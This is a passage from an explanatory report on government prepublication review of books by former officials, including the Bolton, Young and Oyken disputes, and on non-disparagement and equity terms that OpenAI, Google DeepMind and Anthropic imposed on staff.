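The written response must show which parts of the text the author may publish unchanged, which need changes and which must be left out. The agency must document its reasons, but the directive does not require it to share them with the author. The agency must also allow its reviewers to help the author find unclassified wording. For instance, a reviewer might accept "a foreign official" in place of a reference to a source in a particular foreign ministry. Authors may also point to earlier official disclosures, which is their best argument when the disputed information already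 appears in a government report.

Reviewers have often asked for cuts that had little to do with secrets. Just Security reports that authors have described objections to passages that would embarrass officials, that the agency considered inaccurate, or that repeated unclassified facts from a leak. The directive's stated purpose for review is to protect classified information, but it also lets reviewers flag unclassified material that some other law or regulation may restrict, and "request its removal". Because this is a request, an author can ask which law applies, and has a strong case for keeping the passage if the agency cannot name one.

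An agency can also reverse its decision. The CIA had cleared almost all of a memoir by Thomas Waters, a former employee, by September 2004, according to his legal complaint as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It later raised substantial new objections, and he sued. Under earlier rules, agencies could even punish people for publishing text that their own reviewers had approved. The directive now forbids intelligence agencies to take administrative action against someone for publishing within the scope of an approval. The Justice Department is not bound by this and could still prosecute, though the directive suggests that prosecutors would probably take the approval into account.

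Some negotiations last for years. Nada Bakos, who worked on the CIA team that hunted the militant leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, says she submitted her memoir in 2015 and did not get the agency's cuts until 2017, according to Courthouse News. In 2014, the CIA rejected *The Pickle Factory*, a satirical novel by a former undercover officer who writes as Sam R. Oyken. By his account, a senior official reversed the total ban in 2017, the agency then tried to delete more than half the book, and he fought the cuts sentence by sentence. The novel received final approval in early 2026, according to Enikos' *Αποκαλύψεις από πρώην στέλεχος της CIA*, a Greek article that relays reporting by the *Washington Post*.

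The CIA had some reason for caution about Oyken's novel, because he had worked without the protection of a diplomatic post and former officers said the book contained thinly altered details of real operations. But if the agency could safely clear the book in 2026 after first insisting that he could not publish a word of it, at least part of the original refusal was too broad. Some details may have become harmless over those twelve years, but that would better explain a few deletions than a ban on the whole novel.

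### Appeal and court

An author who appeals must identify the disputed passages, attach the results of earlier reviews and supply sources or other evidence that the information is not classified. An official who did not make the original decision must hear the appeal. This is an improvement for authors at agencies that had no appeals process, but the second official works for the same agency and, like the first, faces no consequences for missing a deadline.

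After that the author can go to court, but the agency's control of the evidence is a serious obstacle. When Anthony Shaffer challenged the cuts to his Afghanistan war memoir, *Operation Dark Heart*, the government refused to let him see the original text on the grounds that it contained classified information and he no longer held a clearance. FAS's *Pre-Publication Review as a Secrecy Battleground* recounts that the government also denied him a secure computer on which to quote the disputed passages for the judge, so he had to contest the deletions without being able to show the court what they were.

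Authors have also failed to justify publishing without clearance by arguing that the agency was late. A former CIA officer writing as Ishmael Jones published *The Human Factor* in 2008 after the agency refused to clear it. He argued that the CIA had missed its own deadlines for the review and the appeal, but Judge Gerald Bruce Lee held him liable in June 2011 for breaking his secrecy agreement (Aftergood, 2011, *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute*).

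An author in the same position would be safer suing for a decision before publishing, relying on the condition in Marchetti's case that review be prompt. But a lawsuit takes time, and an author writing about an election or a war may win the right to publish only after readers have lost interest.

### The review of John Bolton's book

Delay is also the easiest way to interfere with a book for political reasons, because an official can do it without identifying any secrets. The best-documented example concerns John Bolton, who was President Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019 and then wrote a memoir hostile to Trump, *The Room Where It Happened*.

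Bolton submitted his manuscript to the National Security Council, the White House body he had once run. A career information-security specialist led the review. According to Just Security, she and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on successive drafts, and she spent more than a dozen hours going through the text line by line with Bolton. In the spring of 2020 she concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information.

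Bolton needed a letter saying so but never received one. Officials at the National Security Council and the White House Counsel's Office told the reviewer not to issue a final decision. A political appointee with no experience of prepublication or classification review then began a second review of the same text, apparently to delay a book that criticised the president.

Bolton went ahead without the letter. The Justice Department sued him in June 2020, a week before the book was due on sale, and asked Judge Royce Lamberth to block its release. Lamberth refused because hundreds of thousands of copies had already shipped and an injunction could no longer keep their contents secret. But after reading classified evidence from the government, he wrote that Bolton had probably disclosed classified information.

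The government still wanted Bolton's royalties. Bolton asked Lamberth to dismiss the case in July, arguing that he had not broken his agreements. Lamberth let it proceed because the government needed only a plausible claim at that stage, which Publishers Weekly's *Court Rules the DoJ's Case Against Bolton Can Go Forward* calls "a fairly low bar". The Justice Department also asked for a judgment without trial, which would have let it seize the royalties. It dropped the suit without getting that judgment in June 2021, five months after President Biden took office, and Bolton kept his earnings.

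No court decided between the two reviews. Lamberth's remark about classified information was a preliminary view, formed before Bolton could test the second review at trial. The career reviewer's conclusion deserves more weight than the appointee's, given her experience and the time she spent on the text. But she could have been wrong about a particular passage, and the appointee's apparent motive does not prove that he was wrong about every passage.

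Even if Bolton was right about the contents, he might still have lost the book's earnings, because under *Snepp* an author who publishes without permission can lose the proceeds of a book that contains no secrets. Officials who want to stop a critical book therefore have leverage if they can hold back the approval letter. The author must either wait, possibly until after an election, or publish and risk losing everything the book earns.

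Directive 711 addresses part of this problem. It requires reviews to be impartial and free of political bias, and it limits who may read a manuscript. Subject-matter experts should see only the parts they need. But the directive doesn't bar political appointees from taking part, and it binds intelligence agencies, while the National Security Council is not one. It is unclear whether the directive would have changed the outcome for Bolton had it existed in 2020.

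### The criminal case against Bolton

Bolton's later prosecution concerned the notes he kept while in office, not whether he had permission to publish the book. A grand jury indicted him in October 2025 on 18 counts of sending and keeping national defence information. He had typed up accounts of his working days, which he called diary entries, and sent them to his wife and daughter through personal email and a messaging app. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, some entries contained Top Secret information and SCI, including other countries' military plans and intelligence from human sources.

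After Bolton left office, a hacker whom the government links to Iran broke into his email account. Bolton reported the hack but did not tell investigators that the account held national defence information.

John Bolton pleaded guilty to one count in June 2026 and agreed to a fine of $2.25 million. He also lost his federal pension because of the conviction. On 4 December 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years and the defence for probation, which Chuang called "insufficient", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Trump national security adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison* (2026). Bolton must report to prison on 8 February 2027.

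ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) notes that Bolton's fine roughly matches what his memoir earned. So the government got about as much from the criminal case as it had hoped to get from the civil suit, although it punished a different act. Prosecutors did connect the two cases by arguing that Bolton had abused his access to secrets for a book.

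Bolton's lawyers said he kept the diary as a record for historians, and that they knew of no earlier prosecution over a private diary. They also accused the administration of exaggerating the case to punish a critic. The suspicion was reasonable, because Trump had publicly hoped the court would deal with Bolton "harshly". But the investigation began before Trump returned to office, Bolton admitted the offence, and Chuang said classified evidence showed that some of the information was among the country's most closely protected. The evidence of interference in the 2020 review is much stronger than the evidence that the prosecution lacked a proper basis.

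The case shows other authors how little review protects the material behind a book. An agency may remove every secret from a manuscript before clearing it, but the author's notes and early drafts still contain them. A spouse is no more authorised to read those drafts than a publisher is. Former officials should therefore leave secrets out of the first draft and any notes they keep at home, rather than rely on reviewers to remove them.

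### Zachary Young and the deleted manuscript

A dispute from the summer of 2026 is about whether the author can find out what the agency objects to. Zachary Young, a Navy veteran who had worked with the CIA, won a defamation case against CNN in 2025 over its reporting on his efforts to get people out of Afghanistan. He then wrote a memoir, *American Spy*, with a co-author for HarperCollins.

In a letter sent on 26 June 2026 and obtained by Fox News, the Justice Department said that the book's subject included "classified or other sensitive national security information" and that Young had no permission to publish. The department said officials had instructed him to delete every copy. It threatened a civil suit and a referral to prosecutors, and claimed a right to all his proceeds. Young says HarperCollins then told him it would not proceed with the book until he resolved the dispute.

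Young told Fox News that he had cooperated with the review from the start and that the CIA had refused to identify any classified passage. He also says that the CIA itself confirmed his background to CNN reporters and that the trial made it public. He thinks the agency is embarrassed. The Justice Department did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

Most other details come from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site that openly sympathises with Young. *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript* (Fondacaro, 2026) describes a letter in which the CIA's Author Review Office told Young and his publisher to delete everything about the book, and criticised him for writing it before he had approval. *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book* (Fondacaro, 2026), published at the end of July, reports Young's allegation that the agency had since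 sent him contradictory letters.

The two sides disagree about whether a proper review has taken place. The Justice Department warned against publishing "without providing the United States with the opportunity to review the manuscript", while Young says the review ended in total refusal. If he submitted the full text and the CIA refused to mark any passage, the agency did not follow the directive, which requires its response to separate what an author may publish from what must stay out. An agency may withhold some detail to protect sources, but it is hard to see how that could justify giving no guidance on any page of a book that deals largely with a public trial.

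Young's argument from publicity is weaker than he suggests. The CIA may have confirmed to a reporter that he once worked with it, and an official confirmation counts for more than a leak, but it would cover only what the agency confirmed. Young described his training in secret ways of passing messages at the trial, but a former officer's testimony is not an official disclosure. The most likely fair outcome is a book with some passages removed, which is what review is meant to produce.

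### People bound by a clearance and a company contract

Some people need to satisfy both systems. Suppose the AI researcher who wants to criticise a former employer had also worked on the company's contract with an intelligence agency and held a clearance for it. The researcher never worked for the government and so has no former agency, which means the essay has to go to the agency that sponsored the clearance.

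Many contractors will not know which agency that was. ODNI tells them to ask their employer's security office or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles industry clearances. DCSA is the better choice for a critic of the company, because asking the security office would alert the employer that an essay is coming.

Approval from the government or the company does not bind the other. Government reviewers check for classified information, so they may clear a paragraph that reveals the company's trade secret, and the company can still sue over it. The company can consent to an account of its government work, but it cannot release the researcher from government review.

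The two duties can apply to different sentences of the same essay. The unpublished training method and the criticism of the company's leaders concern only the company, as long as the method is unconnected to the classified project. A passage on how the intelligence agency used the company's model probably has to be submitted for government review, and the company may also consider it confidential information about a customer.

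The order of the steps also matters, because the researcher may not show the classified-project passage to an uncleared lawyer before the government has reviewed it, even to ask whether the company's NDA allows it. But sending the agency a draft full of the company's technical details could breach the NDA, unless it permits disclosures required by law or a government agreement. One way round this is to send the agency only the passages of the essay that meet the directive's test, with enough context for reviewers to understand them, and ask a lawyer about the rest in the meantime. Once the agency has answered, the lawyer can read the cleared passages too and advise whether the company could still object to them.

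## What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, tied their vested equity to that promise, and asked them to keep the promise secret. The agreement was secret until 2024, whereas the government publishes the standard forms that bind former intelligence analysts.

Kelsey Piper (2024), a journalist at the news site Vox, made the terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Five days later, Vox published her second report, along with some of the leaked documents.

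### Equity that only OpenAI could turn into cash

OpenAI's staff held their equity as profit participation units, which were claims on the company's future profits. Because the company was private, holders couldn't sell units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that OpenAI organised for investors to buy units from staff. By June 2024 it had held three, the first in mid-2021 and the latest ending in March 2024, according to Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report.

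A former employee therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation both to keep the vested units and to sell them later, and the contracts let the company refuse in either case.

### The condition and the release

The condition came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The company could also, at its own discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who took part in a tender offer.

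New employees accepted the 60-day condition in their hiring paperwork, and few seem to have worried about it. Someone who read the clause carefully could reasonably have expected to promise only not to sue OpenAI.

When they left, employees learned from OpenAI's separation letter that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The agreement covered far more than claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several of its terms. Employees had to keep the agreement confidential "now and forever". They could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone else "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages the company might incur.

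The words "reasonably calculated" left some room for argument. A researcher who published a measured essay on OpenAI's safety testing could claim that it was meant to inform the public. But such an essay is likely to harm the company's reputation if readers believe it, and the clause did not distinguish between true and false criticism. An author who wrongly judged that the clause allowed the essay would owe the company damages with no upper limit.

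The agreement also barred employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. The post interpreted this as covering almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include supporting regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. His reading fits the wording better, because the clause names particular relationships and does not mention the company's value.

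In return for these promises, departing employees only kept units that had already vested, whereas the analyst's agreement at least gave access to secrets. Companies that want such promises usually pay extra severance for them, and it is doubtful that a court would have enforced the forfeiture.

Some readers of the leaked papers suggested at the time that employees could avoid signing the agreement. If the condition required only a general release, an employee could have asked a lawyer to draft a plain waiver of claims and sent it to OpenAI within the 60 days. This might have worked, but the employee would have needed good legal advice quickly.

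### Seven days to sign

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's offer expired after seven days, although its own rules allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity", adding "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

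Most departing employees signed. One who declined hired a lawyer and challenged the first agreement. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. Unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales the company arranged. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them.

This threat was nearly as effective as cancellation, and it let OpenAI truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. When Vox asked whether the company had used access to the sales in this way or planned to, a spokesperson answered about the price instead, saying that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work".

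The spokesperson also left out how much former employees could sell. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million in stock, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), also a copy of a CNBC report. Former employees also typically sold months later than current ones. Even those who had signed everything therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

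### Daniel Kokotajlo refused and Jacob Hilton signed

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would want to say.

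TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* says the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but thought it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When he left, he believed he had given it up.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign preserved less of his freedom to speak than many people assumed, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him. He could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not necessarily publish the internal facts behind that judgment. In June 2024, he and other current and former staff of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked the companies to let employees raise concerns like his.

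Hilton had left OpenAI about a year before the terms became public. He was on good terms with the company and had no plan to criticise it, but he signed the non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to his statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*. OpenAI gained a lifelong promise of non-disparagement from someone who would have kept quiet, at least for the time being, without being paid or threatened.

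Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also signed. In a comment on the LessWrong post, she recalled that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. As far as she could remember, she cared more about being known as someone who kept her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

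Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. The post's estimate that more than 500 people could have signed was based on an incomplete list of former staff, not on signed agreements. Several people on the list then said they had never signed. OpenAI had been asking departing employees for permanent non-disparagement promises since at least 2017, when it was a nonprofit and employees had no equity to lose. It began tying the promises to equity in 2019.

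### OpenAI's retreat in May 2024

After Piper's first report, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources considered this a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but wrote that the company had never used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He also invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him personally, which was awkward for anyone who had promised not to mention that the agreement existed.

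On 22 May, after Vox published the documents, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It began sending messages to former staff on 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In the messages, OpenAI also promised not to cancel the vested units of people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo should have kept the equity he thought he had lost.

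### What the signatures prove

OpenAI's leaders said that the terms were a mistake, that they had not known about them, and that the company had never used them to take anyone's equity.

The claim about taking equity may well be true, but OpenAI had little reason to cancel any while the threat of doing so was getting most people to sign the promises it wanted.

It is harder to accept that the terms were only a mistake. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago." But the clause had not gone unnoticed for five years, because OpenAI's representatives were emailing people to warn them about it. When one former employee challenged it, someone at the company replaced it with a threat to keep him out of tender offers. Even if the team noticed the problem in April, OpenAI did not write to former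 employees until after Vox had reported it.

OpenAI executives signed the leaked papers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice-president of people, signed a separation letter that let departing employees keep their vested units only if they signed a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release with the non-disparagement clause. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

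The letter is strong evidence against Kwon because it stated the condition plainly. He might have approved a template without reading it closely, or someone might have added his signature to a standard form, but either would be a serious failure by the executive who took responsibility for the problem.

The evidence about Altman is weaker. He signed documents that included the power to cancel vested equity, the provision he said he had not known about, so he could have known about it and was responsible for the terms. But chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared, and his signature does not prove that he read this clause or remembered it a year later. Vox describes the incorporation documents as requiring a general release, and Altman could have known this without knowing that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether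 his denial contradicted his signature.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know" about the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked a judge in April 2025 for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration submitted in the case, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov recalled that Altman had told a company-wide meeting he hadn't known about the clause. According to Futurism, after Vox published the signed documents, Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees".

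Markov's account is useful evidence of what Altman told staff. But his conclusion that Altman lied seems to rest on the same signatures everyone else has seen, so it adds little evidence about what Altman knew. The documents show that Altman was responsible for the terms, but not that he lied about them.

### Who remained bound after the release

Former employees received different messages. One quoted an email in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another had an email releasing them only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions (the latter restrict recruiting former colleagues). A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 realised that this left the promise of secrecy in force. They could criticise the company but could not reveal that they had ever promised not to, so they could not announce their release. They asked the human resources department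 for permission and got it.

Barnes also questioned whether her release was binding, because her agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides, and OpenAI had released her in an informal email. Still, OpenAI would have found it awkward to sue former employees after telling the press that it had released them.

The LessWrong post expressed concern that only five people had publicly reported being released. It proposed that former staff who were free to speak should confirm it, so that the public could draw conclusions about those who stayed silent. The idea came from the warrant canary, a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the company later receives one, it removes the notice, and readers can guess why.

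Piper replied in the comments that OpenAI had released many more people than the count suggested. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her they had been released, as did many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get a message, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Her evidence is more convincing than the count because released employees had reasons to say nothing. Some did not want publicity, and others, like the person from 2017, may have thought they were still forbidden to mention the agreement.

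The exception for mutual provisions is more troubling. A non-disparagement provision is mutual when the company also promises not to criticise the employee. According to Piper, the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, and probably the former OpenAI employees leading the rival company Anthropic. Hilton guessed that it applied to the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

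OpenAI had some reason to treat these agreements differently, since a senior employee who had negotiated protection from the company's criticism might not want to lose it. But OpenAI could have released these people from their promises while still honouring its own. The exception kept the restriction on some of the former staff who knew most about decisions at the top of the company.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

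Vox's reports had concentrated on public criticism. In July 2024, further allegations emerged that OpenAI's contracts stopped people from reporting to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. A seven-page letter dated 1 July urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to investigate. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July.

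The whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements broke federal law, citing SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to obstruct reports to the regulator. Warren and Trahan (2024), a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, lists the main allegations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
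- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers' letter called for swift and aggressive enforcement. They argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already reforming its contracts, or other AI companies would learn that they could impose such terms until somebody exposed them.

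OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company had already made "important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". If so, the changes addressed the first allegation but not the others. An employee with no non-disparagement clause could still be bound by a confidentiality agreement that required them to get the company's consent before reporting to the SEC.

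The complaint does not appear to have led to any public finding or penalty by late 2026. That does not show the allegations were wrong, since the SEC generally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without explaining why.

### What members of Congress asked

In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024) on 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They had also noticed that a promise not to cancel equity gave people little protection if the company could stop them from selling it, so they asked OpenAI to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers.

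Kwon replied on 31 July. He promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. He did not answer the senators' question about tender offers, but repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so.

It was strange to avoid the question, because OpenAI had already told its staff in June that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. It had also withdrawn a provision that some holders feared would let it force them to sell back their units at "fair market value". Kwon could have told the senators this and publicly committed the company to the new policy.

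Staff for Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July. In a letter on 1 August, Grassley asked for the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would have directly tested the whistleblowers' claim about consent, because employees who asked for permission evidently thought they needed it.

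OpenAI had not yet provided the agreements when the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) appeared the following day. Liz Bourgeois, another spokesperson, said that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that the company had updated its documents. Altman posted that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions that gave it "the right (although it was never used)" to cancel vested equity. He did not mention the exception for mutual agreements.

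On 8 August, Warren and Trahan followed up on Kwon's statement to the senators that OpenAI's employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. They asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The answer would matter to an employee deciding whether to call a regulator, because an employer can usually rewrite a handbook, and a handbook may not override a signed promise. The two lawmakers also asked for copies of the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July and of the documents it had updated in July.

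### Share sales and exit papers since 2024

OpenAI's later tender offers suggest that it kept at least part of its promise. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the company had loosened its rules for a sale of employee shares to the investment group SoftBank. Earlier rules had made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. Under the new rules, even the leaders of Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

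A much larger sale followed in October 2025. More than 600 current and former employees reportedly took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), a newsletter from Augment, which has a commercial interest in private shares. If that is right, OpenAI was not excluding former staff in general. But the figure combines current and former employees, and it does not show whether people who had refused to sign a release or had criticised the company could sell on the same terms.

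OpenAI described its changes to the exit papers in press statements, messages to staff and a letter to senators, but the revised forms do not appear to be public. The promises it made in 2024 may therefore not match the document that a researcher leaving in late 2026 has to sign. The researcher can ask for the exit papers before resigning, while there is still time to find a lawyer, and check whether the equity plan still requires departing employees to sign them to keep or sell vested equity.

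## Speech terms at AI companies since the OpenAI dispute

OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual because it put vested equity at risk, but other AI companies have also asked staff not to criticise them. Google DeepMind put a lifelong ban on criticising the company in some of its British contracts, and two departing researchers disclosed the ban in October 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

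Some of these clauses are much easier to refuse than others. A new employee accepts the clause along with the job, often years before having anything critical to say. Someone offered severance pay can turn down the money and remain free to criticise, provided no earlier contract forbids it. OpenAI's departing staff had a worse choice, because they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

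### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind after three years because of the company's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. Her last day was 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that she then gave the BBC an interview despite the restrictions in her employment contract. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

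On 21 October, the day Liguori's remarks appeared, Andreas Kirsch posted the clause on X from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit earlier that month over Google's military work. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He says that he raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. If so, Google knew of his objection at least three weeks before the public did.

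Liguori's interview led other British staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of people discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". The clause may bind many more people than joined the discussion. The Washington Post interviewed two current employees and reviewed a contract. The ban in that contract continued after employment and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article on the Post's findings.

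Many DeepMind researchers had accepted the restriction as a condition of being hired, according to Channel 24's Ukrainian account, *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*. In one respect this left them worse placed than OpenAI's departing staff, because they were already bound when they left, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse to sign when he left OpenAI.

It is less clear how much silence the clause caused. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes a post in which Kirsch said colleagues were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Some colleagues discovered the clause only after Liguori's interview, so it can't be the whole explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Liguori described people who feared retaliation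 and felt watched, and those fears could outlast the clause. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation and dedicated channels for raising concerns. Researchers can use those channels to warn senior managers but not the public.

### Why a promise not to enforce is weaker than a deletion

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the "post-termination aspect" of non-disparagement clauses from its terms for new hires. New hires still may not criticise Google while they work there, and existing contracts did not change. Current staff want Google to delete the clause from those contracts as well, according to NDTV.

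A researcher who signed the clause in 2024 has therefore promised never to criticise Google, while a colleague hired in December 2026 can do so the day after resigning. The executive's statement is the first researcher's only assurance that this difference does not matter.

Deleting the clause would end the obligation. If Google only promises not to enforce it, a former employee who criticises the company still breaks a contract and depends on Google to overlook the breach. Google's present executives may well keep that promise, but someone who leaves at 30 needs their successors to keep it for about another fifty years. English courts sometimes hold a company to a promise on which someone has relied, but they may also let the company withdraw it after reasonable notice, and the former employee would have to pay a lawyer to argue the case.

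A former employee could also have trouble proving what Google promised, because the executive was responding to an internal discussion that people probably cannot open after they leave. The promise concerned people who leave, so it is doubtful whether it helps someone who speaks out during a notice period. A publisher's lawyer who reads the contract before the publisher accepts a book will find a lifelong ban and no mention of the promise.

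OpenAI's 2024 assurance to one former employee, which *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records, had the same weakness.

Google's promise still has some value, because the company would embarrass itself by suing a critic after making it. But if Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by removing it. It could release everyone who agreed to the clause by signing a deed, a formal document that would be binding in English law even if they gave nothing in return.

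Spider's Web fairly points out, in Google's favour, that employees are not impartial judges of their employer. They may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a lawful decision. But Google can answer such critics in public, and its confidentiality terms would still protect its secrets if it dropped the ban on criticism.

A UK statute voids the clause wherever it would block a protected disclosure, but a moral objection to lawful military contracts may not qualify as one. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban at all and told the Post that, in that case, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The clause can intimidate people whatever its drafters intended, since few will risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is valid.

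### Anthropic's severance agreements

In 2024, a user of the forum LessWrong accused Anthropic of using secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had since concluded that the practice conflicted with its mission. It began removing the terms on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI started releasing its own former staff from theirs. The OpenAI scandal probably prompted the change.

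The clearest example comes from Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he published the terms he had signed under UK law. Neither side could make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so a true remark could break the agreement if it was disparaging. The clause allowed protected disclosures and reports to police or regulators, an exception Kirsch found missing from the Google agreement he signed two years later. Both sides also had to keep the agreement's existence secret.

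Nanda received a cash payment for signing and had no equity to lose. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. This was a much fairer bargain than OpenAI's, yet Nanda later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered walking away. A lawyer can explain what a clause forbids, but it is hard for anyone to judge the value of being free to make criticism they do not yet want to make. That value may become clear only years later, as in Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir.

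McCandlish at first said that some of the old agreements were unclear about whether signers could mention them, but Nanda's clearly prohibited him from doing so. McCandlish then said that everyone was now free to reveal that they had signed, even if their agreement required secrecy.

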